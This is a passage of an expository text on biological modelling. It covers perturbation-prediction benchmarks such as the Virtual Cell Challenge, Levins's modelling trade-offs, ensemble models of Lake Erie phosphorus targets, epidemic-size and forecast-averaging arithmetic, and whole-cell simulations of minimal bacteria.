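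Early results looked promising, partly because the models used for comparison were weak. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* presented a neural network that beat an earlier one, a model that always predicted no change, and a simple model based on an estimated gene network. Later studies made tougher comparisons. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other neural networks, including GEARS.

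Their first test used human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the networks on all the single genes and half the pairs, then asked for predictions on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random divisions of the data. As a baseline they used a rule that needs no training on pairs:

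prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for unperturbed cells

If the logarithm of a gene's activity is 4 in unperturbed cells, 5 when A is raised and 4.5 when B is raised, the prediction for raising both is 5 + 4.5 − 4 = 5.5. Adding effects on a log scale is the same as multiplying them on the original scale, which is what the yeast researchers did. Every network had a substantially larger error than this rule across the 1,000 most active genes.

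The additive rule is a mechanical rule in Mitchell's sense, and it did well because most effects combine additively. Out of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 clear departures from the rule, or about 4%. The rule misses all of these by definition. The networks were supposed to find them, but none did better than the baseline that always predicts no change. They rarely predicted that two genes would have a stronger effect together than the rule implies, and those predictions were usually wrong.

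The other test was to predict the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. The baselines were a simple linear model and the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. No network consistently beat either baseline. The best predictions came from a linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell type. Training on millions of unperturbed cells helped only a little. This makes sense if many different causal structures could produce the same pattern in unperturbed cells, so that only perturbations can distinguish them.

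Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines and mostly from cancers, but other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three leading methods on ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method beat the best neural networks. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, and describes the question as unsettled.

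### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started an annual contest in 2025 to settle such questions in public. In the first round, teams predicted the effects of lowering the activity of individual genes in human embryonic stem cells, after seeing examples from the same cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all had a higher average error across all genes than the baseline. The winning team combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry that used a regression method from 1970 and finished 15th.

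The contest also showed how hard it is to score such predictions. One measure was meant to reward teams for telling perturbations apart, but one team showed that simply making every predicted change larger raised the score. For 2026 the organisers used six measures and made the task harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to make predictions for cell lines in which they had seen no perturbations, given only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes.

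DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the results of Arc's virtual cell competition. A team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a combined score of 0.4399. Illumina (2026) attributes the win partly to its Billion Cell Atlas, a large private collection of perturbation data. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, using 222 public datasets that they had cleaned and standardized. Xaira Therapeutics, which had trained a foundation model on more than 37 million cells, came third with 0.3263.

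The top five teams all used much the same strategy. They looked up what had happened when experimenters perturbed the same gene in other types of cells, then adjusted the result for the new cells. Published data from two other cell lines covered 298 of the 300 genes in the test. Even Xaira's team combined its foundation model's predictions with measured results and corrected them statistically before submitting them.

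The models captured what different types of cells have in common but did not adjust enough for their differences. When experimenters lower the same gene's activity in different cell types, the measured responses have a similarity of 0.55, whereas the responses predicted by ten leading models had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical perturbation significantly changed the activity of 22 to 44 genes, while the median prediction from Illumina's model was about 500. Scores were noticeably lower for a brain tumour cell line in which perturbations had unusually wide effects.

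The contest also illustrated the practical difference between the rate equation and the stochastic model, because teams had to predict single cells as well as averages. If a gene's average activity falls by half, the gene may be less active in every cell or switched off in half of them. DeepTech深科技 reports that changing only how a model generated single cells, while keeping the averages fixed, could shift its score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

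In December 2026, a foundation model clearly beat the average-response baseline. Wang and colleagues trained CellGemma, a language model, on more than 564 million cells and then on 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines. They tested it in 32 settings held out of training, scoring it by the correlation between predicted and measured changes. CellGemma recovered 49% of the signal a perfect model could recover. The average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

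So simple averages no longer match every foundation model. The result does not overturn the test on pairs of genes, where the baseline was the additive rule. Simple methods remain competitive on narrower tasks. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a method without a neural network did at least as well as several deep models on four datasets.

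### Integration or another partial model?

A virtual cell model is another partial model with its own omissions, not a combination of the Boolean rule, the rate equation and the stochastic model. Most of its training data consist of measurements taken at one time after a perturbation, so it has no equivalent of the breakdown rate g and cannot predict how long a change will take. It also does not give K, the amount of repressor that halves a gene's activity, so a drug designer who wanted that value would still need the rate equation.

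Researchers do integrate models when they build a complete system around such a network. Illumina's team used statistical methods to weight conflicting experiments. The second-placed team had separate components for the direction of a change, its size and its spread among cells. CellGemma learns how each response differs from the average, so its prediction is the old baseline (the average response) plus a learned correction. These are mostly mechanical rules for combining estimates of the same quantity. They also fit Bolinska's account of extrapolation between contexts.

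A larger network might eventually make such extrapolation reliable, as AlphaFold did for most single proteins. But a cell's response to a perturbation often depends much more on context than a protein's structure does. More perturbation data from varied cells would probably help more than additional data from undisturbed cells.

For now, researchers can use the models to choose experiments. Wang and colleagues used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise. In laboratory tests, some of the selected compounds increased GPNMB on the cancer cells and helped the immune cells kill them. The size of the effect varied between cell lines, so the researchers had to measure it in each one.

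## Ecology and epidemics

Ecology and epidemiology depend heavily on models because experiments in these fields are hard to repeat. A cell biologist can perturb a gene in thousands of dishes and compare the results, but an ecologist often has only one lake to study, and an epidemiologist has only one epidemic. Governments also want advice before the outcome is known. Since the 1960s, modellers have argued about how to choose a model and how much weight to give agreement between several models.

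### Generality, realism and precision

In the 1960s, population biologists were trying to join population genetics and population ecology, which had developed separately. Geneticists tracked the frequencies of gene variants, usually in one species and a constant environment. Ecologists tracked several species in a changing environment but treated each species as genetically uniform.

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considered putting everything into one model. It might need about 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the day could not solve the equations, and the solution would have been a mass of symbols with no meaning for a biologist. Faster computers have since made the equations easier to solve, but they have not made the parameters easier to measure or the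 solution easier to interpret.

Levins concluded that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision together, and described three strategies that each give up one of them. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that mattered to one population over a short period and calculated exact predictions for that population. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. For example, they used general predator-prey equations that ignored time lags, and hoped that the errors would cancel out. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models often assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they could predict which of two groups of species would be more specialised, but not by how much.

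In 1993 Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the three qualities need not conflict. They counted a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, and as more realistic if it takes account of more of the variables known to have an effect. They compared two equations for the growth of a population N:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + aN²

The second equation allows for crowding when a is negative and turns into the first when a is zero, so it covers every case the first one covers and many others. It also seems more realistic, and its predictions are equally exact once a biologist has filled in the numbers.

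In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) granted that a poor model can improve in every respect at once. He replied that the trade-off applies to the best models available, where improving one quality worsens another. He asked why anyone would stop adding terms to a model if extra terms always improved all three qualities.

He also denied that zero is just another value of a. If r is 0.5 per year and a is zero, the population grows without limit. If a is −0.0005, growth stops at 0.5/0.0005 = 1,000 animals, and even if a is only −0.000001, it stops at 500,000. A biologist who includes the term has to look for crowding and measure it. A model general enough to cover every species would include many terms for predation and competition that have no effect on the species being studied.

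Extra variables can even make a model less realistic. The claim that plants need nutrients is vague but true. If a modeller replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, the model becomes more detailed but leaves out nitrogen, which matters far more to most plants.

Orzack and Sober were right that logic alone does not force a trade-off among generality, realism and precision. But Levins described modelling practice better, because every added term needs data, and errors in those data can make the predictions worse. He noted in 1993 that very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not been conspicuously more precise than simple ones. AlphaFold also fits the trade-off, since it is general and precise but represents almost nothing of how a protein folds.

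### When several models agree

If every model contains false simplifications, biologists need a way to tell which conclusions depend on them. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to the same result, which he called a robust theorem, it probably does not come from any one simplification.

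One of his examples is that species in an unpredictable environment should evolve to use a wide range of conditions. He derived this from a model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of habitats, and a third that included genes.

Levins's example of a fragile result is that populations able to grow quickly should be smaller on average. Some simple equations for limited growth imply this, but he pointed out that adding predators can reverse it. Suppose a population has an upper limit K and a maximum growth rate r, and predators remove a fraction p of it each year. It settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, that is 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster-growing population is larger.

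Orzack and Sober objected that agreement between models proves their shared conclusion if one of the models is known to be true, but not if all of them are false.

In reply, Levins divided each model into a core, C, that all the models share, and a part, V, that differs between them. If C implies the result when combined with every plausible V, then the result follows from C alone. Biologists can rarely try every V, but their confidence can grow as they try a wider range. They still need separate evidence that C is true.

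This is a good defence, but although agreement can show that the assumptions the modellers varied do not matter, it cannot reveal a mistake in the core, which in effect includes anything that all the models leave out.

### Food webs from above and below

Ecologists have long debated whether food webs are controlled from the bottom up or from the top down. In a bottom-up model of a lake, more nutrients lead to more algae, more of the tiny animals that graze on them, and more fish. In a top-down model, more fish lead to fewer grazers and therefore to more algae. Mitchell cites a 1997 paper by Mathew Leibold and colleagues, who found evidence for both views and proposed a model that includes both kinds of control.

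A simple textbook model of algae (A) and grazers (G) shows how the two can combine:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K) − cAG

dG/dt = ecAG − mG

Here K is the amount of algae that the nutrients could support without grazers, and m is the grazers' death rate, which rises with the number of fish. The grazing rate is c, and e is the efficiency with which grazers turn algae into more grazers. When both populations stop changing, A = m/(ec) and G = (r/c)(1 − A/K).

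Suppose m/(ec) is 20 and r/c is 100 in this model. If extra nutrients raise K from 40 to 100, the algae stay at 20 while the grazers increase from 50 to 80. If an increase in fish then doubles the grazers' death rate, the algae increase to 40 and the grazers fall to 60.

The prediction can fail if new species arrive. For example, an alga that grazers cannot eat might use up the extra nutrients, so algae increase as well. In studies of lakes, Leibold and colleagues found that short experiments, in which few species come or go, supported models with a fixed list of species. Comparisons between lakes that had diverged over longer periods instead supported models in which the list changes. An ecologist who tested the joint model only in short experiments could easily be wrong about the effects of decades of pollution.

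Leibold and colleagues were careful about how much their model covered. It might describe one subsystem that interacts with others in a larger food web, in which case Mitchell would call it a local unification. Or many such subsystems might act side by side with roughly additive effects, and the model would then work more like a mechanical rule. The equations are the same in both cases, so ecologists have to study the rest of the food web to find out which one applies.

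### Why averages failed in Lake Erie

Lake Erie is Mitchell's main example of concrete integration. In the late 1990s, ecologists were building a model of how its fish would respond to invading zebra mussels, falling phosphorus, toxic pollution and fishing. The model included silica, two forms of nitrogen, three measures of phosphorus, and sunlight that varied by season and location. It also included 36 groups of organisms, including five kinds of floating algae and six kinds of fish that eat other fish.

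The ecologist David Culver explained that the modellers could not just use an average for each of the lake's basins, because plankton and the fish that feed on them respond nonlinearly to light, temperature and nutrients. Averages mislead here as they did for the chain of two genes. Suppose algae grow at a rate proportional to p/(p + 10), where p is the phosphorus concentration. If p is 2 in half of a basin and 98 in the other half, using the average of 50 gives a growth rate of 0.83, but the actual average rate is 0.54.

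The real lake is also very uneven. *A multi-model approach to evaluating target phosphorus loads for Lake Erie* (Scavia, DePinto and Bertani, 2016) reports that the Maumee River, which drains farmland, supplies about 5% of the water entering the western basin but 48% of the phosphorus. The Detroit River supplies over 90% of the water and 41% of the phosphorus. A litre of water from the Maumee therefore contains roughly twenty times as much phosphorus as a litre from the Detroit River.

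This matters for blooms of cyanobacteria, floating microbes that can make the water toxic. The concentration in the Detroit River is too low to produce a bloom. NOAA's *Lake Erie Harmful Algal Bloom Forecast* (2026), a bulletin from the US ocean and weather agency, reported in early September that a bloom covered about 380 square miles and was densest around Maumee Bay. A model that mixed the two rivers together could not explain why the bloom was densest there.

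### Nine models and a phosphorus target

The United States and Canada have used several models of Lake Erie at once since the 1970s, when they agreed on a limit of 11,000 tonnes of phosphorus a year. Later checks confirmed that several of those models had correctly related the phosphorus load to lake-wide averages of phosphorus and algae. Mussels then invaded the lake, and blooms became a serious problem again. A 2006 review found that the old models could not represent the mussels, conditions near the shore or harmful blooms, so the new questions were outside the models' domain of validity.

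The two countries renegotiated their agreement in 2012 and supported a new team, which used nine models to reconsider the limits. The simplest were statistical relationships between phosphorus and blooms, while the most complex simulated currents, sediment and several groups of algae in three dimensions. No single model covered every problem. The modellers ran each one with at least six phosphorus loads, from zero to 125% of the 2008 load, to see how the lake would respond.

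Two of the three bloom models used satellite estimates and the other calculated a daily average, so the threshold for a severe bloom was 9,600 tonnes in the first two and an equivalent 7,830 tonnes in the third. After this adjustment, the models agreed fairly well. To keep the average bloom below the threshold, the Maumee could deliver at most 890, 900 or 1,150 tonnes of phosphorus between March and July, depending on the model.

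The models' results differed more for the central basin, where the bottom water loses much of its oxygen in summer (hypoxia). Depending on the model, the western and central basins together could receive between 3,415 and 5,955 tonnes a year and still keep the low-oxygen area down to 2,000 square kilometres.

Scavia and colleagues saw the general agreement as a reason for confidence in their advice, but some of that agreement came from a shared core in Levins's sense. All three models that contributed to the hypoxia figures had to estimate how much oxygen the sediment would use after phosphorus fell, and two of them adapted their formula from the third. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence for that formula, and Scavia and colleagues call the sediment a key source of uncertainty.

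The agreement about blooms also depended on the choice of year. One model included a trend towards greater susceptibility, and its figure of 1,150 tonnes applied to the lake as it was in 2008. By 2014, the same load would produce an average bloom of 28,000 tonnes, nearly three times the threshold. The other statistical model did not support this trend, and could account for some of the recent large blooms by leaving out July's phosphorus in colder years.

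According to *The United States and Canada Adopt Phosphorus Load Reduction Targets* (2016), the governments decided to cut phosphorus by 40% from 2008 levels. The cuts applied to spring loads from the Maumee and several other rivers, and to the yearly load for the western and central basins, which would fall to 6,000 tonnes. That is slightly above every model's limit for a low-oxygen area of 2,000 square kilometres. The governments' advisers had considered a stricter limit, but feared that it would make the lake less productive and harm its fisheries. The models could help estimate the effects of each limit, but the advisers still had to decide how to balance oxygen against fish.

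The governments set no target for the eastern basin, where the main nuisance is *Cladophora*, an alga that grows on the lake bed near the shore. The modellers had studied it with a chain of three models. The first converted the phosphorus load into a concentration in open water, the second estimated how much of that phosphorus was in the dissolved form the alga uses, and the third predicted the alga's growth. The chain implied that a load below 7,000 tonnes a year would be enough.

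The advisers did not trust the chain enough to base a target on it, because it used average offshore conditions, while *Cladophora* grows near the shore and often close to river mouths. In a later three-dimensional model, local rivers and offshore water could each supply enough phosphorus for nuisance growth, so the goal would be harder to reach than the chain had implied.

### The targets ten years later

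Meeting the targets depends largely on what happens on farms. *Evaluating management options to reduce Lake Erie algal blooms* (2021) used five models of the surrounding land to test changes in farming. Only one realistic scenario led a majority of the models, three of the five, to predict that the lake would meet its total phosphorus target in nine years out of ten. The average of the five predictions missed that goal in every scenario, including this one, so a planner who went by the majority would have judged this scenario differently from one who used the average.

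By 2026 the governments had still not met the targets. In *An Ensemble Modeling Approach to Assess Response to Changes in Nutrient Loads*, Scavia (2026) reviewed the targets using seven updated models of the lake and two of its fish. The combined models predicted that a load of 6,000 tonnes a year would reduce the low-oxygen area from about 6,700 to 3,100 square kilometres. The original target for blooms allowed 253 tonnes of phosphorus each spring, counting only the forms that algae can use, and the new estimate was 227 tonnes. Scavia concluded that both targets are probably sufficient in the current climate.

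The models' results differed more for a warmer lake. In the detailed simulations, controlling hypoxia required further cuts of 52% to 65%. In the statistical model, it required further cuts of 20% to 27% under sustainable development and 34% to 71% under heavy use of fossil fuels. For blooms, the statistical model showed a need for another 9% to 14% by the middle of the century, while the simulations showed no change. The difference may come partly from how the modellers represented warming. The simulations compared a typical year with a warm and windy one, whereas the statistical models used long-term climate projections.

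The fish models also differed about walleye, an important commercial species. A statistical model of past catches predicted an increase from about 382,000 fish a year to 1,256,000 if hypoxia fell to its target. A food web model suggested that walleye might suffer at about the same point, because less phosphorus means less food. The models cover different effects, since the catch model was fitted to past hypoxia and climate, while the food web model follows the supply of food from algae to fish. Averaging their predictions would hide the warning that phosphorus cuts beyond the target could do more harm than good.

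### The size of an epidemic

Epidemic models are the ecological models most relevant to biological risk. In these models, the pathogen is the consumer and the people it can infect are its resource. A single idealisation about those people can greatly change the result.

Modellers use R₀ for the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if everyone were susceptible. Suppose R₀ is 2 in a large, perfectly mixed town where people are immune after they recover and nobody changes their behaviour. Let z be the fraction of residents who have caught the disease by the end of the epidemic. Over the whole epidemic, each resident would on average be exposed to R₀z, or 2z, potential infections. If everyone is equally susceptible, the probability of escaping all of them is e^(−2z). The fraction who escape is also 1 − z, so

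1 − z = e^(−2z)

The solution is about 0.80, so the epidemic infects roughly 80% of the town.

Real people differ in susceptibility, for example because of their age or earlier infections. Modellers often describe such differences with a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter k. A small k means that people differ widely. If the average susceptibility and R₀ stay the same, the fraction who escape becomes (1 + 2z/k)^(−k). For k = 1, this gives

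1 − z = 1/(1 + 2z)

and z is exactly 0.50. The epidemic now infects 50% of the town, 30 percentage points fewer than before. If people differ less, with k = 4, it infects about 70%.

The epidemic is smaller because the most susceptible people tend to catch the disease first, and those who remain are harder to infect. When everyone is equally susceptible, new infections stop outpacing recoveries once 50% of the town has caught the disease, compared with about 29% when k = 1.

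Early in the epidemic, however, the two models predict the same growth. If people remain infectious for five days on average, the number of infected people doubles about every three and a half days in both. Epidemiologists therefore cannot tell from early case counts which model is right, and would need other evidence, such as how often people of different ages become infected after similar exposure.

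Some differences between people don't have this effect. If some people are more infectious than others but no more susceptible, a large epidemic still infects about 80% of the town. A modeller has to know which differences matter for the question and can ignore the rest.

### Averaging forecasts

Epidemiologists who have several models and no strong reason to prefer one can combine the models' outputs into a single forecast, called an ensemble forecast. Starting in 2020, for example, researchers at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them.

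Suppose three teams predict 400, 500 and 900 hospital admissions next week, and the true number is 550. Their errors are 150, 50 and 350, which average about 183. The mean of the three forecasts is 600, an error of 50. The error of the mean is never greater than the average of the individual errors, and it is smaller whenever some forecasts are too high and others too low. A health official who cannot tell in advance which model will be best therefore has good reason to use the mean.

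The median of the three forecasts is 500, which is also wrong by 50, but the median is less sensitive to one extreme forecast. If the third team had predicted 3,000 admissions, the mean would have risen to 1,300 and the median would have stayed at 500.

Neither method can correct an error that all the models share. Suppose three teams estimate R₀ at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and all assume that everyone is equally susceptible. They predict that the epidemic will infect 73%, 80% and 84% of the town, an average of 79%. If R₀ is really 2 and susceptibility varies with k = 1, the true figure is 50%. All three forecasts are too high, so their errors cannot cancel. The narrow range could also give officials false confidence.

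More generally, each model's error can be divided into a part b that all the models share and a part e that differs between them:

error of the average = b + average of the e's

As modellers add more models, the average of the individual errors e tends towards zero if these errors are independent and centred on zero, but the shared error b stays the same. Ten more models that assume uniform susceptibility would make the forecast more stable without bringing it closer to 50%.

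Scavia's work on Lake Erie has a similar gap. Scavia reports that the individual models' results varied too widely and that the ensemble's result was more cohesive and reliable. But none of the climate calculations considered that climate change may increase runoff from the surrounding land. Even if the ensemble gives the right phosphorus limit for a warmer lake, farmers may have to do more than expected to stay within it.

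One way to reduce b is to include a model that makes a different assumption. Averaging the uniform model and the one with k = 1 gives 65%, which is closer to 50% than the uniform model's 80%. But 65% would be correct only if susceptibility in the town happened to vary by an intermediate amount. To integrate the models, an epidemiologist would measure how much susceptibility varies and put the right value of k into the equation.

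The difference is greater when each model contains a cause that the other leaves out. Suppose susceptibility varies with k = 1, and people reduce their contacts by a quarter throughout the epidemic, which lowers R₀ from 2 to 1.5. One team models only the variation and predicts that 50% will be infected, while another models only the reduced contacts and predicts 58%. The average is 54%, but a model with both causes predicts 33%, which no weighted average of the two forecasts could produce because it is lower than either.

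A joint model takes more work and more data, so an ensemble is often the sensible choice for forecasting next week's hospital admissions. The teams can also correct their models as new data arrive, which limits the damage from a shared omission. For forecasts of the whole epidemic, that correction comes much later. In the town where R₀ is 2 and k = 1, the number of infected people would start to fall after about 29% had caught the disease. The three teams that assumed equal susceptibility would have expected the fall to start at 44% or later, and before it began, the case counts would have given them little reason to doubt their models.

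## Joining submodels in a whole-cell simulation

Partial models are harder to join for a living cell than for an epidemic, where joining two causes may take only one more term in an equation. A cell has dozens of processes that affect each other, and biologists describe them in different kinds of mathematics. In a whole-cell simulation, each process keeps its own partial model, called a submodel, and a program runs all the submodels together. A modeller can see exactly where one process affects another, which isn't possible in the learned virtual cell models.

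### Twenty-eight submodels and one shared state

Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues described the first simulation to include every gene of known function in an organism (*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, 2012). They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, gathered data from more than 900 publications, and divided the cell's functions into 28 processes.

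The model's builders used whatever mathematics suited each process. For example, they treated the breakdown of RNA as a series of random events. An mRNA that lasts five minutes on average has about a 1 in 300 chance of breaking down in any given second. For metabolism they used flux-balance analysis, which needs few measured rates. In this method, modelers assume that the cell uses up each intermediate chemical as fast as it makes it, and typically look for the reaction rates that would give the fastest growth. Neither method would work for the whole cell, because biologists have not measured enough rates to treat every reaction as a random event, and the balance assumed in flux-balance analysis does not hold for a chromosome, which the cell copies once per lifetime.

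The submodels exchange information through 16 variables that together describe the state of the cell, such as the number of each kind of molecule and the cell's mass and shape. For each simulated second, the program goes through three steps:

1. It reads the current state and divides scarce molecules among the submodels that need them.
2. It runs each submodel for one second, as if the other processes had stopped.
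3. It adds the resulting changes to the shared state.

The program repeats these steps until the cell divides. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* gives a running time of ten hours, or about 36,000 rounds. The real cell takes about as long to divide.

Karr and colleagues assumed that the processes are approximately independent within each second. Over longer periods the processes interact, because each submodel starts every second from a state that the others have changed.

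### Sharing a limited supply

Many processes draw on ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Suppose the cell has 100 units of ATP, and the submodels for making RNA and making protein each need 70 units in the next second. If each ran separately on the full supply, together they would leave 100 − 140 = −40 units, which is impossible. If the program shares the supply in proportion to need, each submodel gets 50. If it supplies the protein submodel first, that submodel gets 70 and the RNA submodel gets 30.

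The length of the time step also matters. Suppose the metabolism submodel makes 40 new units of ATP during the same second. With a one-second step, the new ATP arrives after the program has shared out the old, so RNA and protein still get 50 each. With half-second steps, each gets the 35 units it needs in the first half, which leaves 30. Metabolism then adds 20, so each gets 25 in the second half, for a total of 60 each. With steps of a tenth of a second, each gets 68, and with very short steps the amount approaches the full 70.

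The sharing rule and the time step are not part of either submodel, yet here they change the amount of ATP available for making protein by up to 40%. A modeller can check the time step by shortening it until the results stop changing. The sharing rule is harder to check because it is a claim about biology. Enzymes that bind ATP tightly keep working when it is scarce, while others slow down, so setting the right shares requires measurements of those enzymes.

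### What the first simulation predicted

The most interesting result was about the timing of cell division. Before a cell copies its chromosome, proteins have to assemble at the point where copying starts. In the simulations, the length of this waiting stage varied by 64% from cell to cell and that of the copying stage by 39%, but the length of the whole cycle varied by only 9%. Karr and colleagues found that cells that waited longer had built up a larger store of DNA building blocks, so they copied their chromosomes faster.

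A simplified example shows why the two stages compensate for each other. Suppose copying takes 600 units of building blocks and the cell makes one unit per minute. If copying starts after 100 minutes, the cell has 100 units stored and needs another 500 minutes to make the rest. If copying starts after 300 minutes, it needs only 300 more. Either way, the cell finishes copying at 600 minutes. This effect appears only when the submodels for starting replication and for metabolism share a store of building blocks.

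Karr and colleagues also disabled each gene in turn and recorded whether the simulated cell could still grow and divide. The results agreed with earlier experiments for 79% of genes. That is much better than chance, but most of this bacterium's genes are essential (382 out of 525, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*), so guessing that every gene is essential would be right about 73% of the time. The proportion may be different among the genes that the simulation covered. Unlike that guess, the simulation also shows what goes wrong in each case, for instance that a cell grows normally at first and then slows as it runs out of a protein.

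Some of the model's wrong predictions were useful. The simulated cell died without a gene called lpdA, whereas real cells without it grew slowly. Karr and colleagues looked for another gene that could do the same job and found nox, which has a similar sequence. They calculated that about 5% of the Nox enzyme's maximum capacity would be enough to explain the observed growth. They inferred nox's backup role from its sequence, its position and this calculation, but did not test it directly.

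### Contradictions in the data

*M. genitalium* is difficult to study in the laboratory, and only 27.5% of the parameter values in the simulation came from experiments on it. Most of the rest came from other species. In 2020 some of the same researchers published a model of *E. coli*, which biologists have studied for decades. For *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation*, Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues collected more than 19,000 parameter values, all from *E. coli*. Their model includes 1,214 genes, or 43% of the *E. coli* genes whose functions are well understood.

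When the researchers ran the model with the published values, the simulated cells took 125 minutes to double, compared with 44 minutes in the laboratory. The measurements could not all be right, although the problem was not visible in any single dataset. The researchers still had to find out which values were wrong, as they would if two sets of protein data did not overlap.

Macklin and colleagues ran 20,000 short simulations, each time raising or lowering a random tenth of the parameters fivefold. The results suggested that the abnormal growth came from the enzymes that copy DNA into RNA and from the ribosomes, which make protein. Increasing either one alone did not restore normal growth, but increasing both did. They therefore used the measured doubling time to recalculate how often the cell copies the genes for both into RNA. The rate for the copying enzyme's genes had to roughly double,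 so the rate for most other genes had to fall to about 89% of its original value to keep the total amount of RNA the same.

In the corrected model, the cell doubled in the right time, but this was no longer a prediction, because the doubling time had been an input. The corrected numbers of ribosomes and copying enzymes per cell gave better support, because they matched well with separate estimates that the researchers had not used to build the model.

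The model also led to new predictions about how long proteins last. Biologists often estimate a protein's half-life from the amino acid at one end of its chain. For some proteins, the resulting rate of loss differed more than tenfold from the rate of production, even though the two should balance in steadily growing cells. In cells that double every 44 minutes, the same production rate maintains about 21 times as much of a protein if its half-life is ten hours rather than two minutes. Macklin and colleagues predicted whether seven proteins would have longer or shorter half-lives than the usual rule implied, and experiments confirmed all seven predictions.

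One of the seven was CdsA, an enzyme that cells need to make their membranes. Simulated cells given the short half-life from the rule often ran out of CdsA and could not make enough membrane. The new measurements suggested a half-life of around ten hours, which removed the problem.

Integrating submodels is useful even to biologists with no interest in simulating a cell. Two laboratories that measure different quantities cannot compare their numbers directly, but a joint model can show that the numbers conflict.

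### A minimal cell in three dimensions

Another group has simulated a bacterium with fewer genes. Researchers associated with the J. Craig Venter Institute removed genes from a natural bacterium until they had a cell with 493, called JCVI-syn3A. It is roughly spherical, about 400 nanometres across, and divides about every 105 minutes.

*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) presents two models of a minimal cell. The well-stirred model treats the molecules as evenly mixed, while the spatial model gives each large molecule a position and has it drift through the crowded cell until it meets a partner. The spatial model was too slow to run for a whole cell cycle. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) extends the spatial approach to the complete cycle,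 including growth and division. *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026) reports how much computing the new model needs.

| Simulation | Simulated time | Number of cells | Computing time per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-stirred, 2022 | up to 120 minutes | 207 | about 4 hours |
| Spatial, 2022 | 20 minutes | 8 | 8–10 hours on a graphics processor |
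| Spatial, 2026 | 105 minutes | 50 | 4–6 days on two graphics processors |

In the well-stirred model, cells took an average of 97 minutes to double their surface area, close to the measured 105 minutes. The model's average leaves out 33 simulated cells that ran out of a chemical they needed to take up sugar, whereas the measured figure comes from a whole population, which may include unhealthy cells.

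The average half-life of mRNA was 3.4 minutes in the well-stirred model from 2022 and just under 2 minutes in the spatial model from the same year. Experimenters had measured about 2 minutes in a related bacterium. The models' results differed even though the well-stirred model used some of the spatial model's numbers for RNA breakdown, which shows how much can change when a modeller replaces movement through a cell with an average rate.

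Thornburg and colleagues found that rapidly growing cells contain more than three copies of the point where chromosome copying starts for every copy of the point where it ends, a ratio that neither 2022 model could reproduce. The ratio is this high because a cell begins a new round of copying before it finishes the last. The well-stirred model did not allow such an early start, so its ratio could never exceed two. The 2026 model matches the ratio measured by DNA sequencing, as well as the doubling time, mRNA half-lives and number of ribosomes. Its match with the cell's growth is weaker evidence, because Thornburg and colleagues used microscope images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows.

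### What composition software checks

*Multi-scale models of whole cells* gives the length of the *M. genitalium* program as nearly 3,000 pages of code. Replacing one submodel in a program that long is risky when modellers have written the connections between submodels by hand, so researchers have developed general tools for composing models.

The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) is a standard file format for listing a model's molecules, reactions, rates and units. An extension lets one model contain others and specify which of their variables represent the same quantity. Vivarium is a program for running submodels together. Each submodel lists the variables it reads and changes, and Vivarium connects it to shared stores of those variables. *Whole-cell modeling of E. coli colonies enables quantification of single-cell heterogeneity* describes how researchers rebuilt the E. coli model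 in Vivarium, added submodels of the cell's response to two antibiotics, and combined many simulated cells into a growing colony.

Tools for joining submodels can check whether every name refers to something the model defines, whether units agree, and whether each submodel has the inputs it needs. For example, they can detect when a modeller has connected a concentration of ATP to a variable measured in number of molecules. But they do not check whether the submodels' assumptions are compatible.

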